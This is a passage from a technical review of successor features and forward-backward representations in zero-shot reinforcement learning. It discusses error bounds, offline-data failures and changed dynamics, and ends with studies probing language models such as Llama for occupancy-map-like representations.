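Here φ_max is the greatest length of any feature vector, wⱼ are the weights of the tasks whose optimal policies the agent has stored, and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new task to an old one. The bound depends only on the distance to the nearest old task. The last term, ε, is the largest error in the estimated values.

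The distance limits how much the rewards of two tasks can differ. The difference is at most φ_max‖w − wⱼ‖ at any one step, and at most 1/(1 − γ) times that over the discounted future. The bound includes this difference twice because the best policy for the new task may earn that much more than any policy could in the old task, and the stored policy may earn that much less in the new task than in the old one. Both gaps can widen as the new task moves away from all the old ones. Once the distance equals the length of w, the bound is no smaller than the gap between the highest and lowest values any policy could have, so it guarantees nothing.

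The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but moves the new task far from the old one. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for rewards outside the span of the features φ, equal to 2/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between the true reward and φ·w. For the spoiled food, the largest difference is 1.5 and the term is 30, although the animal loses only 1.9.

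Barreto and colleagues tested GPI in a simulated four-room building, where the agent had to reach a goal while collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. There were three kinds of object, and their rewards changed every 20,000 steps, making 250 tasks. The GPI agent's average return was more than double that of a method that reuses old policies without successor features. That method's return was about twice that of Q-learning, a standard TD method. GPI did well even when the agent had to learn its features from data gathered in the first 20 tasks.

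In a second experiment, a simulated arm with two joints trained on four of 12 target positions, and its performance on the other eight also improved. The choice of features weakens this evidence. The designers used the negated distances to all 12 targets, which ensured in advance that the features could express every test reward.

### One pair of networks for every task

A library of policies grows with the number of tasks. Universal successor features avoid this by giving the network the reward weights w as an input, so that it predicts ψ for the best policy under those weights. The designer still has to choose the features or train them separately. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced the forward-backward (FB) representation, which learns the features together with the occupancies.

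The forward network F takes the current state s, an action a and a task vector z. The backward network B takes a possible future state s′ (and, in the original version, the action taken there). Each network outputs d numbers. Their dot product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) approximates the occupancy of s′, divided by how common s′ is in the training data, for an agent that takes a in s and then follows the policy for z.

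To turn a reward into a task vector, the agent averages the reward times B over the states in its data:

z = average of r(s′)B(s′).

If the task is just to reach one state, z can simply be B of that state. The value of an action is occupancy times reward, summed over future states, and with this choice of z the sum reduces to

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)·z.

By definition, the policy for z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. If F and B are exact, these products are the policy's own action values. The policy is then greedy with respect to its own values, which makes it optimal, and the agent gets it without any planning.

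Training uses recorded moves and no rewards. Each update goes roughly as follows:

1. Draw a task vector z at random, and a recorded move in which action a led from s to s′.
2. Find the action a′ that the current policy for z would take in s′.
3. Draw an unrelated state x from the data and move F(s, a, z)·B(x) toward γF(s′, a′, z)·B(x).
4. Raise F(s, a, z)·B(s), to count the visit to s itself.

Steps 3 and 4 adapt the TD rule for occupancy to networks. Because step 2 takes the next action from the policy for z, the result is no longer random-walk occupancy, even if every recorded move came from a random walk. The recording supplies only the outcome of each action. In the two-step tree, if z encodes the tree's rewards, an exact F predicts that an agent that has gone left will always take the rewarded branch, so going left gets its full value of 1.

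Touati and Ollivier prove that the loss from using imperfect networks is at most 3ε × (largest reward)/(1 − γ), where ε is the average error in F·B for the relevant policies. In their experiments, FB compared well with methods designed for reaching goals in mazes, a simulated robot arm and a version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man with pixel input. About 100 dimensions were enough for navigation. The agents found their way over long distances, but the representation blurred rewards locally, so they were less precise about where a reward lay.

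In practice, the maximum in step 2 is often approximate. Touati and Ollivier used a softmax during training, which picks better actions more often but not always, and later versions for robots with continuous movements train a separate policy network. F then predicts the occupancy of that imperfect policy. For example, suppose a softmax chooses each branch at the tree's junction with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). With τ = 1, F predicts that the agent will take the rewarded branch only 73% of the time, so left has a value of 0.73, which is lower than the 0.75 on the right. With τ = 0.5, left has a value of 0.88, which is higher.

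The training is also circular, because every change to F alters the policies whose occupancies F is supposed to predict. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that the standard convergence proof for TD methods does not apply to FB training, so it is unclear whether the training converges to the correct solution.

### How many dimensions are enough?

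Zheng and colleagues also prove that an exact FB representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, because the occupancy table for any policy is invertible and a product of two narrower matrices cannot be. A maze with 100 cells and four actions would need 400 dimensions, and no finite number is enough for a continuous environment. With fewer dimensions, the error in the optimal Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. For example, if the products of reward and B average to zero, z is zero and the agent treats the reward as absent, however large it is.

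The three-cell corridor shows what gets lost. Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, use features that one step of a fixed reference policy only rescales. If φᵢ is such a pattern (an eigenvector of the transition matrix) and λᵢ is the factor by which a step rescales it, the discounted sum of its future values is

ψᵢ = φᵢ(1 + γλᵢ + γ²λᵢ² + …) = φᵢ / (1 − γλᵢ).

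The agent can therefore calculate the successor features instead of learning them. For a random walk in the corridor with γ = 0.5, the patterns are:

| Pattern (left, middle, right) | λ | 1/(1 − γλ) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | −1 | 0.667 |

A reward of 1 at the right end is 0.25 times the first pattern, minus 0.5 times the second, plus 0.25 times the third. Multiplying each part by its factor and adding the results gives values of 0.167, 0.333 and 1.167, the same as the full table. If the agent drops the third pattern to save space, the values become 0, 0.5 and 1, which still lead it to the right. But a reward of 1 in the middle consists of only the first and third patterns. Without the third, all three cells have a value of 1, and the agent cannot tell where the reward is.

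*On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this result holds more generally. When an SR is compressed to its k strongest patterns (its top singular vectors), the reward that causes the most error is approximately the strongest pattern left out. The strongest patterns tend to be broad, so this kind of compression preserves an environment's layout but loses fine detail.

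Designers of low-rank methods usually hope that the omitted patterns are weak. Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025), in *Shift Before You Learn*, show that in an ordinary occupancy table they are not. None of the table's singular values is below 1/(1 + γ), however many states there are. The 0.667 in the corridor is exactly this minimum. The weak patterns come from the first few steps, when the agent's whereabouts still depend on exactly where it started. Dubail and colleagues therefore leave out the first k steps and predict only the occupancy after that. In a building with several rooms, a random walk soon spreads through the room it started in, and from then on a few numbers describe its whereabouts well. (The shift would not help in the corridor, where the walk alternates between the middle and the ends for ever.)

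Dubail and colleagues tested this shift in a maze with 104 states and four actions, using a uniform random policy, a rank of 40 and greedy choice. Leaving out the first three steps consistently gave the best chance of reaching a randomly chosen goal. Larger shifts did worse when the agent learned the occupancies by TD, because the more distant future is harder to estimate. The shift discards rewards in the agent's immediate surroundings, which matters little for a single distant goal but could matter a lot in other tasks. They studied only the evaluation of a fixed policy, so their results do not show whether shifting would help FB, where the policies change during training.

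### Which tasks to train on

Adding dimensions lets a network express more rewards, but it also makes the training tasks less informative. Most methods create these tasks by drawing z uniformly from all directions in d-dimensional space. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, point out that what a robot can do varies along relatively few of these directions. A random unit vector typically has a component of about 0.14 along any given direction in 50 dimensions, and about 0.03 in 1,000. In most random tasks, all policies therefore earn nearly the same reward, and the network gets little guidance on which is better.

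Bendib and colleagues instead take tasks from the recorded data. They cut out stretches of movement, add up the discounted features along each stretch, and use the direction of the total as a task vector. They tested this on the simulated robots Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped, with seven ways of learning the features, including FB. Scores on new tasks such as running, jumping and flipping rose by 20% on average. The method did better in 13 of 15 tests and about equally well in the other two. Uniform sampling got worse beyond about 100 dimensions and nearly failed on Cheetah and Walker at 750 and 1,000, while sampling from the data held up much better. Mixing uniformly sampled tasks back in generally lowered the scores.

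The test tasks were all things a robot of that shape might plausibly do, which favours training on recorded behaviour. The method helps less when the useful behaviour is rare in the data, and it cannot recover a reward outside the span of the features.

Di Ventura and colleagues measured these trade-offs in a four-room grid with 104 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, small enough for them to calculate every error exactly. They divided the error into three parts:

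| Method | Reward outside the span | Missing policies or dimensions | Error in the learned predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with GPI | Falls as features are added | Rises with more features if the number of policies is fixed | Small |
| Universal successor features | Falls as features are added | None | Larger, and rises with more features |
| FB | None | The largest part, but falls with more dimensions | Larger, and rises with more dimensions |

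The total was similar for all three methods. FB has "none" in the first column partly because its loss appears in the second column instead. FB does not assume that rewards are weighted sums of given features, but it still loses some rewards when it has too few dimensions.

### Finding the task vector by trial and error

In the usual tests, the agent receives a batch of states with their rewards and computes z from them. Bendib and colleagues, for example, revealed the rewards of 5,120 states for each task. If the reward comes from a person's reactions or from electricity prices, such a batch may not exist, and the agent has to discover the reward by acting.

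In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) use the trained policies to explore. After each step, the agent updates its estimate of the task vector z by regression and tracks which features it has seen too rarely to be sure of their weights. It then picks the task vector whose policy is expected to give the best combination of estimated reward and visits to uncertain features. Over time, it prioritizes uncertain features less and settles on its best estimate of z.

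In a nine-by-nine grid with nine features and noisy rewards, the agent could follow the best policy after about 100 to 150 observations. That is more than the 81 labelled states needed to describe the grid completely, but not prohibitively more. Bagot and colleagues drew the rewards from within the span of the features. No vector of feature weights can exactly represent rewards outside that span.

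### Going back to a fixed policy

FB gives up the fixed policy to get optimal plans, but some recent methods bring it back because occupancy is easier to learn for a fixed policy. Zheng and colleagues propose one-step FB, which learns occupancy only for the policy that collected the data and then chooses actions greedily for each new reward. Learning from a fixed policy removes the circularity in FB's training. In small test problems, one-step FB came 100,000 times closer than FB to its target representation. Across ten simulated control domains, two of them with image inputs, it scored 24% higher on average. *ABI* (2026) also learns from the behaviour in the data. It predicts the results of short action sequences and uses the predictions to steer existing policies without training a new one for each task.

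If a random walk collected the data, one-step FB learns random-walk occupancy and improves on it once. It would still go the wrong way in the two-step tree, and Di Ventura and colleagues stress that it is not guaranteed to be optimal. It scores better than FB, which suggests that, on these benchmarks, FB's training errors hurt performance more than stopping after one round does. A more reliable way of training FB could reverse the result.

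Côté-Gauthier and colleagues choose the random walk deliberately. Their agent keeps the patterns with the largest factors, learns only the weights w, and acts greedily on the resulting random-walk values. They tested it in a maze with 84 free cells and four actions, using 128 of the 336 possible patterns. The goal moved between two places every 250,000 steps. The agent's return stayed close to the maximum except for brief dips when the goal moved. DQN and SimpleSF, a network that learns successor features from images, lost most of their return each time the goal moved.

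Both versions of the spectral agent had information that their rivals lacked. One started with patterns computed from a million random steps, and the other was given its current cell, while the rivals had to learn everything from images. Acting greedily on exact random-walk values also happens to give a shortest path from every cell of this maze, so the experiment could not show how much using them can reduce performance. Performance fell when the researchers replaced the random walk with the agent's own average behaviour as the reference policy. The agent had spent most of its time on the routes to the goal, much as Dayan's early agent did when it lost what it had learned about the rest of the grid.

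With exact values, predictable moves and a single positive reward, the greedy agent is certain to reach the goal from anywhere a random walk could, though not always by the shortest route. This is because the random-walk value of its state must grow by a factor of at least 1/γ at every step before the goal, and it can't grow forever. The guarantee no longer holds when there are also penalties. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a mouse that can reach some cheese only through a corridor with lava on both sides. Even if the corridor is one cell long, a random move from that cell has a 1 in 4 chance of reaching the cheese and a 1 in 2 chance of reaching the lava. With rewards of 1 and −1, the cell has a value below −0.25, so the mouse never enters it, although it could walk straight through. The researchers therefore left lava out of their test maze, and they plan to add a second set of outputs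 that learns the values of the policy the agent actually follows.

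## What fails when the data or the dynamics differ from training?

An FB model can adapt to a new reward without further training, but it learns all its predictions from recorded transitions. Its target for the occupancy of a state x, γF(s′, a′, z)·B(x), combines the recorded next state s′ with the current policy's choice of action there, a′. This target can be inaccurate if the recordings contain no example of a′ in s′, if the environment has changed and the recorded action no longer leads to s′, or if s′ is only a sensor reading that several situations produce. Successor features have the same weaknesses because they learn from a target of the same form.

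### Actions missing from the data

In a table, the row for an untried action keeps its starting value, usually zero. A network instead extrapolates a value for every action from the actions in its data, and some of these values are too high. The policy picks the action with the highest value, so it tends to pick one whose value is overestimated, and the overestimate then enters the training target for the preceding state. An agent that learns by acting would try the action and correct the estimate, but an agent that learns only from recorded data can't make that correction.

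Even a small overestimate can grow large. Suppose a robot's recorded moves leave it in much the same state and earn nothing, so their true value is 0. The network's estimate for an untried action is 0.1 higher than its estimate Q for the recorded one, and training shifts both together, so the gap remains. The target for the recorded action is γ(Q + 0.1), and repeated training brings Q to 0.1γ/(1 − γ), which is 0.9 for γ = 0.9 and 9.9 for γ = 0.99. If the estimate for the untried action is instead 5% higher and γ is 0.98, each round multiplies a positive estimate by 1.029, so the estimates keep growing.

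Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that FB agents trained to steer a point mass through a maze overestimated values. Their predictions were higher when the dataset was smaller and less varied, although the resulting policies earned little reward. In another test, Jeen removed every leftward move from the dataset. The remaining moves were enough to reach either of two goals, but FB reached neither after a million training steps.

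Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, examined the occupancies FB predicted. Many were negative, which is impossible for a real occupancy, and others were enormous. Zheng and colleagues attribute this partly to untried actions, but also to networks that are too simple and a training objective that does little to constrain the scale of the predictions.

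One-step FB, which learns occupancy only for the policy that collected the data, can use the recorded next action in its target. When it does, untried actions can't corrupt what it learns about recorded ones. But it still acts greedily after training, so it may choose an untried action whose value it overestimates.

### Staying close to the recordings

Jeen's remedy adds a penalty to FB training. For every task vector, the penalty lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises the values of recorded actions. With this penalty, the agent reached both goals in the maze without leftward moves. Jeen also trained agents on samples of 100,000 moves from three sets of recordings and tested them on 17 tasks. The average score was 148 with the penalty and 99 without it. The penalised agents scored 20% higher than CQL, which uses a similar penalty but trains on the reward for each task.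 On narrower recordings, from agents that had practised a single task, they scored 6.8 times as high as FB but lower than CQL.

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues propose BREEZE, which keeps the learned values closer to the data. It trains an additional network to estimate, for each state and task, a value near the highest among the recorded actions. One of FB's two training objectives then uses this estimate instead of the policy's own choice. The policy is a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. It learns to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher values. BREEZE also replaces FB's networks with more elaborate ones.

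The scores below come from their experiments with one set of exploratory recordings. Jaco is a robot arm.

| Recordings | Robot | FB | FB with Jeen's penalty | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 moves | Walker | 264 | 350 | 525 |
| 100,000 moves | Quadruped | 176 | 233 | 474 |
| 100,000 moves | Jaco | 7 | 9 | 36 |
| Full set | Walker | 661 | 653 | 693 |
| Full set | Quadruped | 671 | 609 | 725 |
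| Full set | Jaco | 32 | 46 | 84 |

It is unclear whether Jeen's penalty reduces performance when data are plentiful. Jeen found no loss on the full recordings, where the average score was 267 with the penalty and 256 without it. But Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues found lower scores with the penalty in 10 of their 12 combinations of robot and full dataset, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. BREEZE beat FB in all 12 and came second to another method, HILP, in three. Its main drawback is the computation it needs, because sampling from a diffusion model is slow. Avoiding untried actions can't explain all of BREEZE's gain, because its Quadruped score in the last comparison fell from 725 to 685 when the researchers put back FB's original networks.

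Both studies reported scores from the point in training when test scores peaked. Someone with only recordings could not identify that point, so these methods would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

An agent that stays close to the data also misses whatever the data omit. If the data leave out the rewarded branch in the two-step tree, a cautious agent will go right for 0.75. That choice is sensible given its evidence, but the agent will never discover that it could have had 1.

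### Features learned without a policy

Untried actions can also distort the features that describe each state, because FB learns its features and occupancies together. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) learn the features separately in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*. Their method, RLDP, encodes a state as a list of features and predicts the features of the next few states from the recorded actions. The targets are encodings of the states that came next in the recording, so no policy has to choose an action.

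A network could meet this objective perfectly by giving every state the same features, but those features would be useless. Jajoo and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem, in which the features of different states grew more alike during training. Even a small penalty that keeps the features varied was enough to fix it.

RLDP then freezes the features and learns successor features by the usual TD rule, so untried actions can still enter the targets at this stage. For their tests on narrow recordings, Jajoo and colleagues therefore added a term that pulled the policy towards recorded actions. They added it to every method, so the tests mainly compare features. RLDP had the highest average on five of six tasks. On recordings from a partly trained two-legged walker, it scored 84 and FB scored 44. On the sixth task, a one-legged hopper, HILP led with 52. The paper reports a significant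 advantage for RLDP over FB on all six tasks, but on the hopper RLDP averaged 44.9 and FB 43.8, and the spread between runs was several times larger than that gap.

With broad exploratory data, RLDP had the highest average on only seven of 16 tasks, none of them with the Walker robot. Its simpler features therefore seem to help most when data are narrow.

Jajoo and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward the agent can lose. The bound multiplies the prediction error by a measure of how differently the best policy and the learned policy use the recorded states and actions. The proof assumes that the recordings cover everything either policy does, so the bound does not apply where data are missing altogether.

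### Several environments in one map

Plentiful data don't help if the environment has changed since the agent recorded them. Suppose the transition matrix for a fixed policy changes from T_old to T_new. The error in the old occupancies is given by

M_new − M_old = γ M_new (T_new − T_old) M_old.

To get the error for one starting state, we multiply how often the agent will now reach each changed state by the change in its transition probabilities and by the occupancy M predicts from each next state, then add the results. If κ is the largest total absolute change in any row of T, the total absolute error in a row of M can be as large as γκ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γκ/2)]. Moving 1% of the probability to different next states gives κ = 0.02. The error can then be up to 1.65 in a row that sums to 10 when γ = 0.9, and up to 99.5 in a row that sums to 100 when γ = 0.99, because a 1% chance of being diverted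 at each step adds up over a long future.

After a single route is blocked, a tabular agent can correct or relearn its rows, but a network trained on recordings usually is not updated. An obvious precaution is to train the network on several environments, but if nothing in the state identifies the environment, the network averages over all of them.

Suppose half the recordings come from a building where the door in front of the agent is open, and half from one where it is locked. Behind the door is a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. In the pooled data, pushing the door works half the time, so TD learning gives pushing a value V that satisfies V = 0.9(½ + ½V), or about 0.82. Averaging the discounted returns of whole runs would give 0.45, because in each building a push either works at once or never does. TD learning gets a higher value because it joins failed pushes in the locked building to successful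 pushes in the open one.

In the building with the locked door, a second door four steps away is open, and going through it would be worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The agent keeps pushing the locked door instead, because it still assigns a value of 0.82 to the next push.

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found a similar problem when they trained FB on grids whose walls and doors moved between episodes. For one state and one goal, they compared the model's top action across many random task vectors. When they trained FB on either of two layouts alone, most vectors gave the same action. After training on a mixture of layouts, the vectors gave different actions and the resulting policy was ambiguous. In two of their larger tests, FB did no better than random movement, and they suggest it was getting stuck at obstacles.

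The remedy is to let the agent infer which environment it is in. A transformer takes a set of moves from a short stretch of exploration, ignoring their order and any rewards, and summarises them in a vector h. It learns by using h, together with the current state and action, to predict the next state. A useful h must carry information about whatever differs between environments, such as the position of a door or the direction of the wind. The forward network F also takes h as input, but B stays the same for all environments because giving it h as well made the results worse.

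In this version, called Belief-FB, the random task vectors used in training still point in all directions. A second version, Rotation-FB, draws them from a cone around h, so different environments use different regions of the task space. The theoretical bound on its error then depends on the most crowded region instead of the total number of environments.

Bobrin and colleagues tested both versions on random mazes (PointMass), a four-legged robot walking in wind (AntWind), and a task with varying friction (Scene). Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

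| Method | PointMass, seen | PointMass, unseen | AntWind, seen | AntWind, unseen | Scene, seen | Scene, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.20 | 0.10 | 390 | 250 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Belief-FB | 0.76 | 0.45 | 680 | 550 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 | 0.55 | 740 | 640 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Told which environment it is in | 0.92 | 0.08 | 780 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The last row is for an agent that receives a label for its environment. It does best in the environments it trained on and worst in new ones, where the label gives it no useful information. A vector computed from the effects of the moves works much better in new environments. For the walking robot, these vectors lie close to a circle, and their position on it matches the wind direction, even for directions absent from the training data.

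The agent has to explore before it can start its task. In the maze tests, it performed poorly when the transformer saw less than one full 100-step episode. Bobrin and colleagues explored with random moves and acknowledge that these may not gather enough information in a more complex environment. They also tested only a few kinds of change. Even with Rotation-FB, scores in the table were 14% to 38% lower in unseen environments than in seen ones.

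### Giving the agent the new dynamics

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, treat changes in dynamics much as successor features treat changes in reward. They assume that the probability of each transition is a weighted sum of known features, with weights p that describe the environment. The values are then

Q = pᵀ τ(s, a, z, q) w,

where w holds the reward weights and τ is a learned matrix. The vectors z and q are the reward and dynamics weights of the task whose policy the agent is considering. If p equals q, this is the ordinary value of that policy. If they differ, the formula uses the new dynamics for the first step and the old dynamics for every step after that.

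Nikulski and colleagues extend the earlier bound for generalised policy improvement (GPI) to cover changes in dynamics. One of the new terms grows with the largest difference between the new dynamics and those of any stored task. The largest difference matters because the agent takes the maximum over all stored tasks, so one with very different dynamics can determine its choice. The bound is therefore useful only when the dynamics change very little. With γ = 0.9, it exceeds the largest possible loss when this difference is about 0.011, which corresponds to moving roughly half a percent of the probability to different next states.

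The experiment used a grid of three rows and four columns, with one blocked cell, one exit worth 1 and one worth −1. The agent moved as intended with some probability and otherwise slipped sideways. The researchers trained each method on four environments, which combined success probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95 with step costs of 0.02 and 0.2. They then tested each method on 620 combinations of success probability and step cost, nearly all within the range of the training values.

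Robust successor features chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. On a grid this small, the difference is less than one cell. The average value error was 0.063 for robust successor features and 0.131 for universal successor features.

At test time, the agent received the true reward weights and the true dynamics weights. Universal successor features have no input for dynamics, so they could not use the second kind of information. They were most accurate when the success probability was a little below 0.8, about the average of the two training values. The comparison shows that the new method can make use of a correct description of the environment. But this is an easier problem than the one Bobrin and colleagues set their agents, which had to infer the dynamics from moves. (Nikulski and colleagues also tested agents that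 estimated the weights from limited experience.)

A version trained with varying dynamics but a fixed step cost had the largest value error, 0.263, yet chose the optimal action 91.3% of the time. As with random-walk values, even large errors don't change which action is chosen if the best action still has the highest value.

### When one observation stands for several situations

Whether the door is locked is a hidden variable, which the agent could infer by remembering one failed push. A network without memory has to give the same prediction for every situation that looks the same. That prediction then enters the targets for earlier states, so the error spreads even to states where the agent's observations are unambiguous.

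Jeen separates two ways in which incomplete observations harm an FB agent. If F and the policy receive them, the agent mispredicts the results of its actions. If B receives them, the agent may misidentify the task, because it computes the task vector from examples of rewarded states and the observations don't fully identify those states.

Jeen corrupted the observations of three simulated robots, either by adding noise or by blanking out 20% of the observations. In five of the six combinations of robot and corruption, FB scored less than half of what it achieved with complete observations. Jeen then added memory networks that summarised the last 32 observations and actions. This version scored higher than plain FB in every case, and on Quadruped it nearly matched the score with complete observations. Giving FB its last four observations and actions instead helped on two robots but lowered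 its score on Cheetah.

Jeen also changed the robots' mass and damping, a kind of friction. Training used 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual values, and the tests used 1 and 2 times those values. On two of the three robots, plain FB did as well at the usual values as an agent trained for them. At double the usual values, it fell behind on all three. FB with memory did about as well as the other methods or better in every case, with the clearest gains on Cheetah and Quadruped when the values were doubled.

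This seems to conflict with Bobrin and colleagues' finding that FB fails even in environments it has seen. A likely explanation is that averaging over environments hurts performance most when they call for opposite actions. A robot of medium weight can walk well enough with a gait between those for a light and a heavy one, but there is no useful compromise between going to the left door and going to the right one.

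### Do one-step models suffer less?

A one-step model trains on recorded next states, so its targets never include its own guesses about untried actions. It may still be wrong about those actions, but the error doesn't spread to other states during training. A change in the environment also affects only the predictions for the moves that changed. Jeen describes a method by Seo and colleagues that trains several one-step models for different dynamics and, at deployment, picks the one that best predicts the latest moves.

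The errors return when the agent plans, because a planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward and may find one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. One-step models therefore need safeguards too. In MOReL, another method that Jeen describes, the agent trains several models and plans as though any move on which they disagree led to a dead end with a large penalty.

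Errors also build up over long plans, because the model predicts each state from the last one it predicted. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 37% chance of being right for all 100 steps of a plan. After its first mistake, it may also be predicting from states that could never occur, where it is likely to be less accurate.

Errors in the estimated one-step transitions T compound in a tabular occupancy map M, even though M predicts the long run directly. If an agent replays a fixed set of recorded moves until its TD estimates settle, it gets exactly the same M as it would by estimating T from those moves and computing (I − γT)⁻¹. A one-step model and an occupancy table learned from the same data therefore give the same values for the policy that collected the data.

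When neural networks are used, a one-step model goes wrong because it has to predict from states it has itself predicted, whereas an occupancy network starts from real states but goes wrong because it learns partly from its own estimates of what comes later. Designers can limit the one-step model's errors by planning a few steps ahead, taking one action and then planning again. But if the plan ends before the reward, the agent needs an estimate of the value beyond that point, which brings back the problems of long-run prediction.

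RLDP offers some evidence that short chains of predictions are manageable. Its features worked about equally well whether the network learned to predict one step ahead or 20. DreamerV2 is stronger evidence because it learned to play Atari games at a superhuman level from experience its own model generated. But it could keep collecting data from the real games to correct that model, which an agent trained only on recordings can't do. None of the FB studies described here compared FB with a one-step planner after the same change in the environment, so they don't show which would perform better.

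## Do trained agents and language models hold occupancy maps?

An FB model holds an occupancy map because its designers built one in. Most game-playing agents and language models have no such component, but training could still have produced something equivalent. Researchers look for it in a network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for a given input.

A correlation between some activations and the entries of M is weak evidence that a network holds an occupancy map, because neighbouring states have high occupancies of each other, so anything that reflects distance will correlate with M. The evidence is stronger if M fits better than rival maps, such as the one-step transition matrix T, and stronger still if altering the activations changes the network's behaviour as an altered M would. The philosophical paper *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational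 content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that even a structure that affects a network's output may correspond to many things in the world, and only some of those correspondences explain why the network succeeds. Showing that a network relies on an occupancy map would therefore require a task in which success depends on how accurate the occupancies are.

### Occupancy-like signals in Llama

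Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to find an occupancy map in the open language model Llama 3 70B. They built a graph of 15 nodes in three communities of five and named each node with an ordinary word. Every node had four neighbours, and two "bottleneck" nodes in each community each had a link to another community. The model read a random walk of 401 words and predicted each next word. They repeated this for 20 runs with different words. After about 100 transitions, the model's accuracy was close to 25%, the best possible when four next words are equally likely.

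They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few active features. At each step of the walk, they also used the TD rule to learn an SR and counts to estimate a transition matrix. The best-matching features had an average correlation of up to 0.62 with the SR and 0.49 with the transition matrix. The corresponding figures were 0.60 for the TD errors that update the SR and 0.18 for a measure of how surprising each transition was under the transition matrix. A simple classifier could also identify the bottleneck nodes from the activations, although predicting the next word doesn't require this information.

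The graph is a good choice because the two maps disagree about it. The table gives exact figures for an agent that starts at a bottleneck and moves at random, with γ = 0.9. (The two bottlenecks in a community have no link between them, or they would have five neighbours.)

| Destination | Probability of going there next | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary node in the same community | 0.25 | 1.14 |
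| Neighbour in the next community | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Other bottleneck in the same community | 0 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary node in the third community | 0 | 0.25 |

By occupancy, the other bottleneck is closer than the neighbour in the next community, although only the neighbour is one step away.

However, the correlations would favour the SR even if the activations only marked the current word, because the largest entry in each row of M is for the current state, whereas T gives that state a probability of zero. A feature that only marked the current word would have a correlation of 0.59 with the exact SR at γ = 0.99, the discount factor listed in the paper, and −0.16 with the exact transition matrix. The figure of 0.62 is hardly higher, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the SR in the experiment was still being learned during the walk. Demircan and colleagues got the same ranking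 from CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities between states. Marking the current word shouldn't favour the SR on that measure, so the activations probably reflect more than the current word and its immediate neighbours.

When the researchers switched off the feature that best matched the TD error, in the 64th of the model's 80 blocks, accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. The communities became distorted in the next block's activations, and later features matched the SR less well. The feature therefore affects the model's predictions. But predicting the next word requires knowing only the current word's neighbours, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model uses long-run occupancies. The paper also describes no control for this task, such as switching off an unrelated feature, although it describes controls for its other two tasks.

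### Graph maps formed from a prompt

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters a random walk over them. They averaged the model's recent activations for each word and plotted the two strongest components of these averages. Once the model had read enough of the walk, the plot looked like the grid.

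To measure the change, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words, a quantity called the Dirichlet energy. It fell as the walk continued and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb rapidly. They concluded that the new arrangement enables the model to do the task. But the new arrangement doesn't always replace what the model already knows. When they put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the two strongest components still showed the usual order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

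*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a well-known mechanism in language models that looks up what followed the current word earlier in the text and predicts the same again. In a random walk, whatever followed a word earlier is one of its neighbours, so copying always gives a valid answer. The circuit has two parts. Previous-token heads bring information about each word's predecessor into its activations, and induction heads use that information to find the word to copy. Arditi removed the heads that most strongly showed each behaviour, out of 1,024 in the model:

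| Heads removed | Probability given to valid next words | Grid visible in the plot? |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Yes |
| 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | No |

Without the induction heads, the model still has its grid but does the task badly. The grid is therefore not enough for good predictions, and it may be only a by-product of the circuit. If previous-token heads add some of the preceding word's activation to each word's own, a word's average activation over many appearances will be a blend of its own and its neighbours'. Arditi tested this by taking 16 random vectors and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. A single round of this produced a clear grid.

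Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because the model's accuracy did not rise as they expected a copier's to. But they assumed that a copier would be perfectly accurate after a word had appeared once or twice. A circuit that becomes reliable more gradually wouldn't follow that curve. Arditi's account doesn't explain why the grid appears only late, since previous-token heads are active from the start of the text.

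### Why random walks produce maps that look like the SR

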